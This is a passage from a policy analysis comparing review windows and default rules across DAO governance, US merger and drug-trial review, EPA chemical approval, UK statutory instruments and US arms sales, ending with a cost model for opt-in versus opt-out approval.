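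Speed is another argument for a vetoer. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of emergency interventions on blockchains, found that small groups of signers took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, security councils took about 90 minutes, and on-chain votes took days. The difference between signers and councils hardly matters when a proposal has a week to run, but a vote may be too slow if a late swing passes the proposal and leaves only the timelock period to stop it.

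The Ethereum Name Service, or ENS, faced this problem. Its timelock lasts two days, and its documentation (ENS) explains that members who wanted to cancel a proposal had to use the same process as the attacker. So a cancellation started after the hostile proposal passed would probably come too late. ENS proposed a security council that could cancel proposals directly.

It is harder to settle who should decide what counts as an attack. The Venus proposal was clearly one if its purpose was theft, but members can also disagree in good faith about how to use a treasury. The 2022 attack on Yam came during such a dispute, just after a narrow majority had voted to let token holders redeem their share of the treasury. In a later proposal on Yam's voting page, three guardians described a rival group's plan for unredeemed money as an attack on the treasury. Members passed that proposal, so the guardians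 had public support, whereas one person with veto power could have blocked the rival plan without persuading anyone.

A vetoer with unlimited power could cancel a proposal for its own removal. A guardian may also have far more power than it needs to veto proposals. According to the 2022 proposal that created Moonwell's *Break Glass Guardian*, its three volunteers could declare an emergency and transfer administrative control of any part of the system to a preset address. The security firm Halborn audited Moonwell's contracts that year and rated the role's excessive privileges a medium-severity problem, which it lists as solved.

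DAOs without a vetoer don't necessarily avoid concentrated power. Those that vote off the blockchain already depend on a trusted party to carry out proposals. In a crisis, people may also step in with powers much broader than a vetoer's power to cancel a single proposal. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on tokens and won control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker got away with $1.8 million. To save the rest, the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected network, halted it for about 24 hours and moved tokens out of the attacker's wallet.

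The evidence favors having a vetoer in DAOs where anyone can buy votes and passed proposals execute automatically, provided that the vetoer can only cancel proposals and that members can replace it. However, nobody seems to have counted wrongful vetoes, so claims about the harm a vetoer can do rest mostly on argument.

ENS also tried a weaker safeguard while it prepared its security council. It delegated the votes of 3.8 million tokens to a program that can vote only against proposals. This gave defenders a large block of opposing votes, but the majority still decided the outcome. Somebody also has to notice a hostile proposal and trigger the program's vote before voting closes.

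## Why do merger and drug-trial waiting periods lead to real review?

When several DAOs came under attack, the warning came from a security firm or an exchange that had no duty to give one. Two US government systems rely less on luck because it is someone's job to read what companies file. One is the waiting period for large mergers. The other applies to companies planning to test a new drug on people, which must send their plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and normally wait 30 days. Both systems are opt-out, meaning the company can go ahead unless the government steps in.

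### How a merger filing moves through the agencies

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 created the waiting period for mergers. Before then, rival companies often merged quietly and hoped that their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. This hope was reasonable because courts often would not undo a completed merger even when the government could show it was illegal, as explained in the *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* from the FTC and the Justice Department (DOJ).

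Whether a deal needs a filing depends on its value and sometimes on the companies' sales and assets. The minimum value rises most years with the size of the economy, and was $126.4 million from February 2025. Some kinds of deal that rarely threaten competition are exempt. For most of the rest, both buyer and seller fill in a standard form about the deal, their industry and their own businesses.

The buyer also pays a fee, which is higher for larger deals. *During the Initial Waiting Period*, a chapter of a legal guide to merger review, describes how an attorney or compliance specialist in the FTC's Premerger Notification Office then checks the filings for technical compliance. A computer tracking system links that office with its counterpart at the Justice Department.

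The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. Staff at both agencies look for deals that need investigating, but only one agency investigates any given deal. They decide which one through a process called "clearance," in which one agency clears the other to investigate. The deal itself still has to wait. The FTC explains that the investigating agency can then get non-public information from the merging companies and others in the industry.

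If the agency has no concerns, it can let the 30 days run out or end them early. If it needs more information, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The deal then can't close until both companies have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed (10 for a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale). The companies control much of the timing, since a slow response prolongs their own wait. The Justice Department recently added a targeted version of the second request, which Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes as friendlier to business.

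An agency that still objects after all this generally has to persuade a judge. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the court ruled against the agency. The challenge still had some effect, because GTCR sold part of its competing coatings business after the FTC sued.

### How many deals get a closer look?

Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025. The agencies could have issued a second request for 1,944 of them. The rest were mostly incomplete, withdrawn or not reportable after all.

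| Stage | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Investigated by either agency | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |
| Challenged | 16 | 0.8% |

The agencies challenged 18 deals, including two that nobody had reported under the Act. Five of the challenges were lawsuits, five were settlements, and in the other eight the companies dropped or restructured the deal. The previous year was busier, with 59 second requests and 32 challenges (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). Because an investigation can run from one year into the next, the last row of the table includes some deals from before 2025.

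Large deals got far more attention. The agencies investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, but only 7 of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million, and they issued no second requests for those 195. This shows that staff sort the filings, but it is weak evidence of how carefully they read the small ones, because a deal's value is easy to find without reading much else.

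Early termination is better evidence that the agencies read the filings, because someone has to decide that a deal is harmless. In fiscal year 2020 the agencies ended the wait early for 861 deals, more than half of those eligible. The American Action Forum reports that they suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later. In fiscal year 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests for early termination.

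That leaves roughly 1,500 deals in 2025 that received neither an investigation nor an early termination. Someone checked that the forms were complete, and agency staff decided not to investigate. The public record doesn't show how long each decision took.

### What happened when smaller deals no longer had to file?

A 2001 change in the law made it possible to see what the filings had accomplished. Congress raised the minimum reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a later study of the same change. Mergers between those values were still illegal if they harmed competition, and the agencies could still sue to stop them, but the companies no longer had to give notice or wait.

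*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines what happened to the newly exempt deals. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. A general merger boom would increase mergers in both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the exemption from the state of the economy.

Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to reduced scrutiny. The earlier review requirement had therefore prevented many mergers without anyone having to object, because companies expected an objection and did not propose them.

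This is the best evidence in either system that a delay window changes what people do. The agencies kept their legal powers over small mergers but hardly used them, which suggests that the power to stop something has little effect without a reliable way of hearing about it. The study doesn't show whether the notice or the wait mattered more, because the exemption removed both.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that more mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean less competition. Two small rivals may merge because one business is cheaper to run than two. On that view, the old rule may have deterred some useful mergers along with the harmful ones, and counting mergers can't distinguish the two kinds.

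Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis partly answers this. Microeconomic Insights reports that the agencies policed reported dialysis mergers effectively, while exempt ones almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring a filing for every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits, so the benefits would exceed the cost even if these estimates were far off. But dialysis patients need treatment near home, so even a small merger can leave them with one provider. The benefit would probably be smaller in industries with national markets.

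### The 2021 surge

The number of eligible deals more than doubled in fiscal year 2021, from 1,580 to 3,413, and stayed above 3,000 the next year. In August 2021 the FTC warned companies that its investigation of a deal might continue after the waiting period ended, and that they would be closing at their own risk if they didn't wait for it to finish. In *Making the Second Request Process Both More Streamlined and More Rigorous*, Vedova announced further changes at the FTC's Bureau of Competition, citing the surge and the bureau's limited resources.

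The warning was legally sound because the end of the waiting period does not make a harmful merger lawful. It may also have discouraged a few companies from closing. But an investigation that continues after closing brings back the difficulty of undoing a completed merger, which Congress passed the Act to avoid.

The annual figures suggest that the surge strained in-depth reviews more than the first look. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* puts the share of deals investigated in fiscal year 2022 at 9.6%, close to the 9.7% in 2025. Because there were far more deals in 2022, that comes to about 290 investigations, compared with 189 in 2025. Second requests did not keep up with the number of deals. From 2016 to 2020, the agencies issued them for 2.75% of eligible deals. At that rate, they would have issued about 178 over the next two years, but they issued only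 113.

The two agencies also responded differently. The FTC's second requests rose from 23 to 43 in the first year of the surge, then fell back to 25, although filings stayed high. The Justice Department's did not rise, going from 25 to 23 to 22.

A staff shortage is the obvious explanation for the 65 or so missing second requests, but the extra deals may also have been less worrying on average. Cheap borrowing, for example, could bring in many buyers who don't compete with the company they are buying. The figures can't separate these explanations, though the FTC's own warning suggests that the staff shortage probably contributed.

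### What should companies have to file?

A reviewer with only 30 days needs to know early on what the companies do. On February 10, 2025, the agencies introduced a longer form that required more information about the deal, the companies' ownership and the markets where they compete. The agencies estimated that it would raise the average time to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 105. Companies rushed to file before the change, and reported 213 deals that February but only 75 in March.

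The longer form was mandatory for about a year. A federal district court in Texas struck it down on February 12, 2026, holding that the FTC had exceeded its authority, and on March 19 an appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Companies now use the old form unless they choose the new one. The appeal was still pending as of August 2026. The agencies maintain that the old form, nearly 50 years old, is inadequate for modern mergers, and the FTC is considering a new rule whatever happens in court.

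A&O Shearman doubts that the extra paperwork helped, because the agencies investigated about the same share of deals as before. This is weak evidence, since a better form could help staff investigate the right 10% of deals without changing the percentage. A better form could also save time on harmless deals. A&O Shearman finds little sign of that, as early terminations in 2025 remained far below their 2020 level, but this comparison is also hard to interpret because the agencies had only just brought early termination back.

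### The FDA's 30-day review of a drug trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company or researcher, known as the sponsor, submits an investigational new drug application, or IND. Its three main parts cover the drug's pharmacology and toxicology, its manufacture, and the plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to decide whether the trial is safe to begin. It can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way.

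The order usually comes from the director of the FDA division responsible for that application, or from someone acting for the director. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds. For Phase 1 trials, which are the earliest tests in people, they include:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- investigators who lack the training or experience to run the trial
- a misleading or incomplete brochure for the investigators
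- too little information to assess the risks
- excluding men or women who could have children from a trial for a life-threatening disease, because of possible harm to fertility or to a fetus

For the larger Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, the FDA can also object that the design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

A problem in any part of the file can lead to a hold. A toxicologist may find that the animal studies don't support the proposed dose, and a chemist may find a potentially dangerous impurity. A physician may notice that the plan doses every volunteer at once with a drug that has a high risk of sudden reactions, when staggering the doses would limit how many people are hurt. Because the file is divided among specialists, no single reviewer has to understand all of it.

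The FDA can stop a trial because it has insufficient information to tell whether the trial is safe, so the sponsor has to make the risks clear. At a DAO, by contrast, a member who can't make sense of a payload has no special reason to vote no, and the proposal may pass.

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. It can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. The sponsor then answers every deficiency, and the FDA has another 30 days to review a complete response. The trial can't start or resume until the FDA notifies the sponsor that it may, whereas without a hold it could go ahead if the FDA did nothing. After a second request, a merger can still close if the agency does nothing once the companies comply.

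A retrospective study covered all 1,410 initial applications that the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research received in fiscal year 2013. The center placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by clinical and then toxicological ones. More than half of the trials on hold became active within a year. Hold rates were similar for commercial and academic sponsors, and for rare and common diseases.

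The study is more than a decade old. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* links to a later count of 380 holds at the same center in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years. That total probably includes holds on trials already in progress, so it does not mean the rate for new applications has tripled.

### Have staff cuts weakened the reviews?

The FDA lost many employees to layoffs and early retirement in 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that more than 1,000 jobs were still open in November 2026 and that drug companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. The agency also lacks a permanent head. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term. This probably affects the 30-day review less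 than an unfilled toxicologist job does, since division directors usually decide whether to put a trial on hold.

So far the main deadlines seem to have held. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarizes an Endpoints News analysis that found the cuts mostly did not slow reviews of new drugs. It adds that the agency now has much less margin for error. But the analysis covers drug reviews in general, and on-time decisions don't prove that reviewers read as carefully as before.

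The work surrounding the deadlines has apparently suffered more. In Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Staffing Constraints Extend Planning and Review Timelines* (2026), consultant Charlie Paterson describes longer waits for meetings and late feedback on early trial plans. Fierce Biotech's *'An unwinnable situation'* reports that the drug company Daré shelved a Phase 3 trial because of FDA delays. Daré's chief executive said the agency had previously responded on time.

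Delays of this kind are frustrating but fairly safe. Under an opt-out rule, a staff shortage would be more dangerous if it let a trial start because nobody had time to find the problem. That would leave hardly any trace unless someone got hurt. The FDA does not appear to have published a 30-day hold rate for 2025 or 2026. A lower rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since it could result from either better applications or hurried reviewers.

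The antitrust agencies also have staffing problems. A&O Shearman mentions significant turnover in 2025. In September 2026 the FTC abolished a rule requiring former employees to obtain ethics clearance before working on certain matters. One reason given in the FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2026) is that the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists.

### Why a low rate of intervention can be consistent with real review

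The antitrust agencies challenge fewer than one reported deal in a hundred, and the FDA let more than nine in ten new trials proceed in 2013. Someone who saw only those figures might suspect rubber-stamping, which means approving an item without examining it enough to have been able to reject it. But the share of items that reviewers stop depends on two things besides their diligence. One is prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are in fact harmful, and the other is how often reviewers stop a harmless item by mistake:

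Share stopped = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Suppose reviewers stop 1% of 1,000 items, and every item they stop is harmful. They caught all the harmful items if there were 10, but missed 90 if there were 100, so the 1% figure alone doesn't show how many harmful items got through.

Good review can also lower the intervention rate by discouraging harmful filings. If companies drop their worst mergers because they expect a challenge, as Wollmann's results imply, reviewers will find less to object to in the remaining filings. Similarly, in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's center for biological drugs, writes that sponsors fear holds so much that they routinely submit more data than the agency needs. This is partly a complaint, since the extra data cause delays, but it also suggests that sponsors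 expect the agency to review their filings closely.

Some interventions also happen too early to appear in the statistics. When the FDA persuades a sponsor to fix a trial plan before the 30 days are up, the trial is counted as proceeding normally. Sponsors can also meet with the agency before they apply. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS, reports an average of 380 days between requesting that meeting and filing the application. Sponsors may therefore have spent a year preparing for the FDA's reviewers before the 30-day review begins.

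The FDA is now trying to do more of the work earlier. In a pilot program it opened in September 2026, outside research institutions help sponsors prepare, and the agency reviews parts of an application as they become ready. The FDA (2026) hopes this will reduce the risk of a hold during the 30 days. If it succeeds, the hold rate will fall because reviewers are doing more.

Every year, the antitrust agencies and the FDA show that they can intervene. The antitrust agencies issue second requests and the FDA imposes holds, which delay companies and cost them money. By contrast, hardly any of Term Finance's depositors could cast a veto.

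### What the two systems have in common

| Feature | Merger review | Drug-trial review | Term Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewer | An FTC office, staff at both agencies, then one investigating agency | An FDA division and its director | None identified |
| Prescribed file | A standard form from each company | Toxicology, manufacturing and trial plan | A short notice and raw code |
| Deadline for the reviewer | Usually 30 days | 30 days | About six days, with nobody responsible for meeting it |
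| Power to stop or extend | Second request, then a lawsuit | Clinical hold | A vote that almost nobody could cast |

A deadline by itself accomplishes little, as Term's depositors found. It becomes useful when a particular office has to meet it, because the staff then know that a merger or trial they ignore will go ahead and that people will ask why they didn't review it. The deadline also protects companies, which would otherwise have to wait for an agency with no reason to hurry.

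The required filing helps reviewers understand what they are reviewing. Merging companies have to answer the agencies' questions, and lying is risky because the agencies know who they are. The Justice Department accused the home health company Amedisys of falsely certifying that it had fully answered a request for documents, and Amedisys agreed to pay $1.1 million. The department has also sued the investment firm KKR for allegedly altering and withholding documents in its merger filings. That case is still pending, and the maximum penalty would exceed $650 million. Term's attacker, by contrast, could put anything in a proposal's description, and an anonymous attacker on a blockchain faces no comparable risk.

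The power to extend the wait may be the feature that other delay windows most often lack. A reviewer who can only veto has to decide by the deadline, even if the item is confusing, and may let it through because a veto seems too drastic a response to a suspicion. A second request lets the reviewer extend the wait on suspicion alone. Second requests are expensive for the companies, and agencies might make them too often if they required no work from staff. Having to read everything they ask for gives staff some reason to be selective.

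The filing fee probably helps a little too, because it would make hiding a real merger among many fake filings very expensive. Term's attacker, by contrast, could create proposals for almost nothing.

### What do these systems miss?

Both systems reliably send filings to someone who can stop the merger or trial, but it is much less certain how reliably those reviewers catch the harmful ones.

Merger review has a gap below the filing threshold, where Wollmann found almost no investigations. Some companies also fail to file when they should. The agencies look for these deals in the news and hear about others from competitors and customers. The penalty can reach $53,088 a day, and in fiscal year 2025 the agencies brought three penalty cases for violations of any kind under the Act. That year they also received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed, but the number of unreported deals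 they missed is unknown.

In one of the more serious of those omissions, the medical device company Edwards Lifesciences did not file before buying JC Medical, which was developing a heart valve. A day later it agreed to buy JenaValve, the rival closest to approval for the same kind of device. The FTC sued over the second purchase and a court blocked it, but the first had already closed. Edwards and JC Medical's former owner have since agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC calls the largest penalty for failing to make an HSR filing.

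Reported mergers that the agencies wrongly let through are harder to count. The dialysis research found effective policing of reported deals, but it covers only one industry. The agencies also explain little about the deals they decide not to challenge. Akin (2026) found that the agencies made formal statements about only a fraction of the second-request investigations known to have closed in 2025. Without knowing why staff dropped a case, outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision was sound.

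The FDA's record has a similar gap. The 2013 study followed the 125 applications on hold for a year, but it did not follow the other 1,285 to see whether any volunteers came to harm that a reviewer could have foreseen. The FDA put 8.9% of applications on hold in the first 30 days, but without that follow-up we can't tell how often it should have. The agency can suspend a trial at any point, so a mistake in the first 30 days is easier to correct than a completed merger, though a later suspension does not undo any harm the drug has already done.

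## What happens when silence counts as approval?

Mergers and drug trials can go ahead if the reviewing agency does not object before the waiting period ends. The US review of new chemicals worked the same way until Congress reversed the default in 2016. The chemical review is a useful test because the same agency has reviewed the same kind of product under both rules.

A company that wants to make a new industrial chemical must usually send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice describing the chemical, the expected volume and its uses. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the company could start production 90 days later unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since June 2016 the company has had to wait until the EPA makes a determination about the risk, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report from the Government Accountability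 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The company must wait even if the EPA misses its deadline, which is still 90 days.

### How the EPA used its 90 days under the old rule

The EPA did look at the notices, and for most chemicals its silence reflected a decision not to review them in detail. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) describes a screening stage, after which about 20% of notices went on to a detailed review. Staff set most of the others aside because computer models predicted low toxicity or because few people were likely to be exposed.

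Between 1979 and June 2016, companies submitted 40,151 of these notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 1,729 consent orders, which set conditions on making or using a chemical, and 2,082 notices that companies withdrew when they faced EPA action. Together these account for 9.5% of the notices. Counting only the orders would miss more than half of these interventions.

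But GAO reported that only about 15% of notices to the EPA included any health or safety test data. Tests could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take more than a year, and the law didn't generally require them. The EPA instead used models that compared a new chemical with tested chemicals of similar structure. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but got the effect on algae wrong in about a quarter of cases. The EPA believed its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical, but it based this belief on limited validation studies.

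Once the review period lapsed and production began, a company could also make far more of the chemical than the estimate the EPA had reviewed, or sell it for other uses, without filing again. The EPA could prevent this with a rule requiring notice of significant new uses, but in 2005 it issued such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

### What happened to the queue

Before the change, the EPA reviewed about 1,000 submissions a year and had about 300 under review at any time. By January 2017, about 600 were under review, according to the agency. Denison (2017), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, called the backlog temporary because the new requirements had taken effect immediately and covered chemicals already under review.

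The backlog returned, and the EPA had 583 cases on November 1, 2025. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reports 571 on June 1, 2026. Submissions had meanwhile fallen by more than half, from 864 in fiscal year 2017 to 404 in 2025.

Dividing the number of waiting cases by the number completed in a year gives a rough average wait. Before 2016, with 300 cases waiting and 1,000 completed a year, the wait was a little under four months. In fiscal year 2025, with 583 waiting and 396 completed, it was about a year and a half. Many of the completed cases were applications for exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in small amounts, which get a shorter review. For full notices alone, with 446 waiting and 148 completed, the wait was three years. These estimates assume a stable queue. The EPA also wasn't responsible for all of the delay, because 144 of the 446 notices were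 waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

GAO found that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. EPA officials replied that they hadn't missed the deadline, because in almost all cases the company had voluntarily suspended the review period. But a company that refuses to suspend it still can't sell its chemical without a determination, and may reasonably fear that a hurried reviewer will impose restrictions.

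### Was it the default, the standard or the staff?

Outcomes varied widely after 2016, even though the default stayed the same. These figures come from the November 2025 edition of EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. The percentages are shares of completed notices and exclude the few chemicals that the EPA kept off the market.

| Fiscal year | Notices completed | Allowed without restrictions | Allowed with restrictions | Withdrawn |
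|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 485 | 16% | 56% | 26% |
| 2018 | 262 | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| 2019 | 402 | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| 2020 | 319 | 55% | 29% | 15% |
| 2021 | 184 | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| 2022 | 147 | 23% | 56% | 20% |
| 2023 | 145 | 14% | 59% | 27% |
| 2024 | 216 | 19% | 61% | 16% |
| 2025 | 148 | 18% | 68% | 14% |

A company was about four times as likely to get unrestricted approval in 2019 as in 2018. The EPA probably changed how it applied the legal standard, since the default can't explain the increase and it seems unlikely that new chemicals suddenly became so much safer. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, blamed ambiguous terms in the 2016 law, including "may present unreasonable risk," for the restrictions on most new chemicals. The strict reading has continued. Duvall and colleagues counted only 13 findings in the first half of 2026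 that a chemical or microorganism was unlikely to present an unreasonable risk.

The workload also grew. The EPA used to make formal determinations on about 20% of submissions and "dropped" the rest, which could then go to market. An earlier edition of EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased the work about fivefold. Funding stayed roughly level for the next six years. GAO found that the office responsible had 305 full-time staff in fiscal year 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. By June of that year, its new chemicals division had only two specialists in human health risk assessment.

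Congress could have reversed the default without adding so much work by requiring a signature before any chemical went to market, but letting staff sign off on low-risk chemicals after the same brief screening as before. Much of the backlog therefore probably comes from requiring a fuller finding without the staff to produce it. Late or missing information from companies adds to the delay, because the EPA often has to redo its risk assessments when the information arrives.

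The default determines what happens to a chemical whose review is unfinished. Because more than nine in ten reviews run past 90 days, the old rule would have let many chemicals onto the market before their reviews were finished, unless the EPA had gone back to quick screening. Under the new rule, those chemicals wait. The wait protects people if the new chemical is dangerous, but it can also prolong their exposure to a dangerous chemical that the new one would replace. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. An environmental group answered that companies could reduce delays by submitting more complete information, and that speed was the wrong measure of a safety review. No before-and-after comparison of the health effects seems to exist, so the figures show that the new rule led to more restrictions and longer waits, but not whether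 it made people safer.

GAO auditors interviewed 19 manufacturers for *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Six said the process gave existing chemicals a competitive advantage. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but the complaint is predictable when an opt-in rule applies only to new chemicals.

### An attempt to change the rule again

In March 2026 a Senate committee held a hearing on a draft bill to speed up chemical reviews. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports that Senator Alex Padilla feared the bill would approve chemicals when an understaffed EPA missed a deadline. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, compared such approvals to the 1976 rule and said that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year.

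The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says the draft would do this only through one special pathway. Engler is the firm's director of chemistry, so it is not a neutral reader. The wording still matters because a missed deadline now delays a company, while under an opt-out rule the same staff losses would let unreviewed chemicals go on sale.

Congress has left the rule unchanged for now. Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until December 11, 2026.

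A rule that requires explicit approval also gives outsiders a decision to challenge. In August 2026, two advocacy groups sued over the EPA's approval of two chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Suing would have been harder under the old rule, because the EPA could let a chemical through by doing nothing.

### UK regulations: 40 days to object

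Ministers in the UK make many detailed regulations, called statutory instruments, under powers Parliament has given them. Most of those that Parliament can vote on follow the "negative procedure," under which the regulation stands unless either House objects. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 gives the Houses 40 days to object, not counting long recesses. By convention, ministers wait at least 21 days before bringing a regulation into force, so it may be in force for the second half of the objection period.

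Successful objections are extremely rare. As of 2025, the House of Commons had last annulled a regulation this way in 1979, when it rejected an order ending price controls on paraffin. The House of Lords last did so in 2000, in a dispute over free postage for candidates in London's first mayoral election. In response, the government offered a free booklet of candidates' election addresses.

Inattention is a poor explanation for these figures, because two parliamentary committees examine the regulations. One checks them for legal defects, and the other, a Lords committee, examines their policy and flags those that deserve attention. But an MP who objects usually needs the government to make time for a debate, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and must then defeat a government that normally has a majority. The Lords can force a vote more easily, but it rarely rejects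 regulations because it is unelected. Neither House can generally amend regulations, so members who dislike one clause must reject the whole regulation or let it pass.

Parliament uses an opt-in rule, the "affirmative procedure," for some other regulations, usually the more important ones. These need a vote in favor, typically after a Commons debate of no more than 90 minutes. The Commons hardly ever rejects them either, and as of 2025 had last done so in 1978. This is strong evidence that the default matters little when the proposer controls the votes. But the opt-in rule does force a minister to defend the regulation in public, which may improve some regulations before the vote.

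### US arms sales: 30 days to stop the president

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a large foreign arms sale before going ahead. Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. Until the weapons are delivered, it can also pass a law to stop the sale. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked a sale with a resolution of disapproval.

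Under the original law, Congress could block a sale by passing a resolution in both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. A resolution now has to go to the president, who has just proposed the sale and will almost certainly veto it, so Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to block the sale.

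In 1986, both chambers of Congress voted to stop a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but dropped the Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the 67 it needed. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him. The administration had used an emergency power to skip the waiting period for those sales, so even an attentive majority had no window in which to object.

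Most of the bargaining takes place before the formal notice. The State Department customarily shows a proposed sale to the leaders of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees first, and any of them can place an informal hold on it. Committee leaders held up a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey until January 2024, when Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. The formal notice followed within days. Someone who looked only at the formal review period would see no successful objection, although committee leaders had already used the sale to put pressure on Turkey.

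These holds are only a custom, however. In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with sales to Israel even though Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had not lifted his hold. The National Security Powers Act, a bill introduced in 2021, would have required Congress to approve certain large sales. A simple majority voting no in either chamber could then have stopped such a sale, whereas stopping one now takes two-thirds of both chambers. Changing the default would matter much more in the US than in the UK, because the president often lacks a reliable majority in Congress.

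### What can a low veto count tell us?

A low veto count could mean that nobody was watching, that the people watching couldn't secure a veto, or that they had already got what they wanted. The remedy depends on the cause. An alert would help if nobody was watching, but it wouldn't help an MP who already opposes a regulation and can't get a debate.

Other records can help tell these explanations apart. Questions, committee reports and requests for information show that people are reading. Failed objections suggest that the objectors lack power, especially if a majority voted for them, as in the arms cases. Withdrawals and revised proposals, such as the EPA's 2,082 withdrawn notices, suggest bargaining. If a queue has none of these records, as at Term Finance, inattention is the most likely explanation.

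### Which default is better?

The best argument for opt-out rules is that most pending actions are routine and most eligible voters won't vote on them, so requiring approval would stall routine changes, as it probably would have at Term. Parliament would have a similar problem if it had to debate every minor regulation. An opt-out rule lets reviewers ignore routine items and spend their time on the few that look dangerous, as the EPA did when it reviewed only a fifth of notices in detail.

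The argument for opt-in rules is that a proposal can't pass just because nobody read it. An attacker who slips a proposal into an unread queue gains nothing by waiting, and a proposer who wants an answer has a reason to get someone to look. This protection fails if the proposer can supply the approval. Term's attacker passed a formally opt-in vote with their own shares, and UK ministers can normally count on their own party's votes.

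A simple comparison shows when each rule costs less. Suppose nobody examines an item. Let q be the chance that it is harmful, H the loss if a harmful item goes through, and D the loss from blocking a harmless one. The expected loss is qH under opt-out and (1 − q)D under opt-in, so opt-in is better when:

H ÷ D > (1 − q) ÷ q

If one unexamined item in a hundred is harmful, opt-in is better when letting a harmful item through does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Proposals that can empty a treasury probably meet that test, because postponing a routine change to the treasury's settings usually does very little harm. A change to the wording on a website probably doesn't meet it. New chemicals are harder to judge, since blocking a safe one may prolong the use of a worse one.

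The value of q can also depend on the rule, because attackers look for queues where silence means approval. A treasury's clean record therefore doesn't guarantee that its next proposal will be as safe as the earlier ones. This favors opt-in for any action that a stranger can propose and nobody can undo. Opt-out is usually better when the proposer is known and the action is easy to reverse.

### Why an opt-in queue backs up or gets waved through

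Changing the default does not give reviewers more time. In fiscal year 2025, the EPA received 175 notices and completed 148 reviews, so its queue grew by about 27, apart from a few invalid notices. The queue will keep growing until the agency hires more people, companies file fewer notices, or reviewers spend less time on each one.

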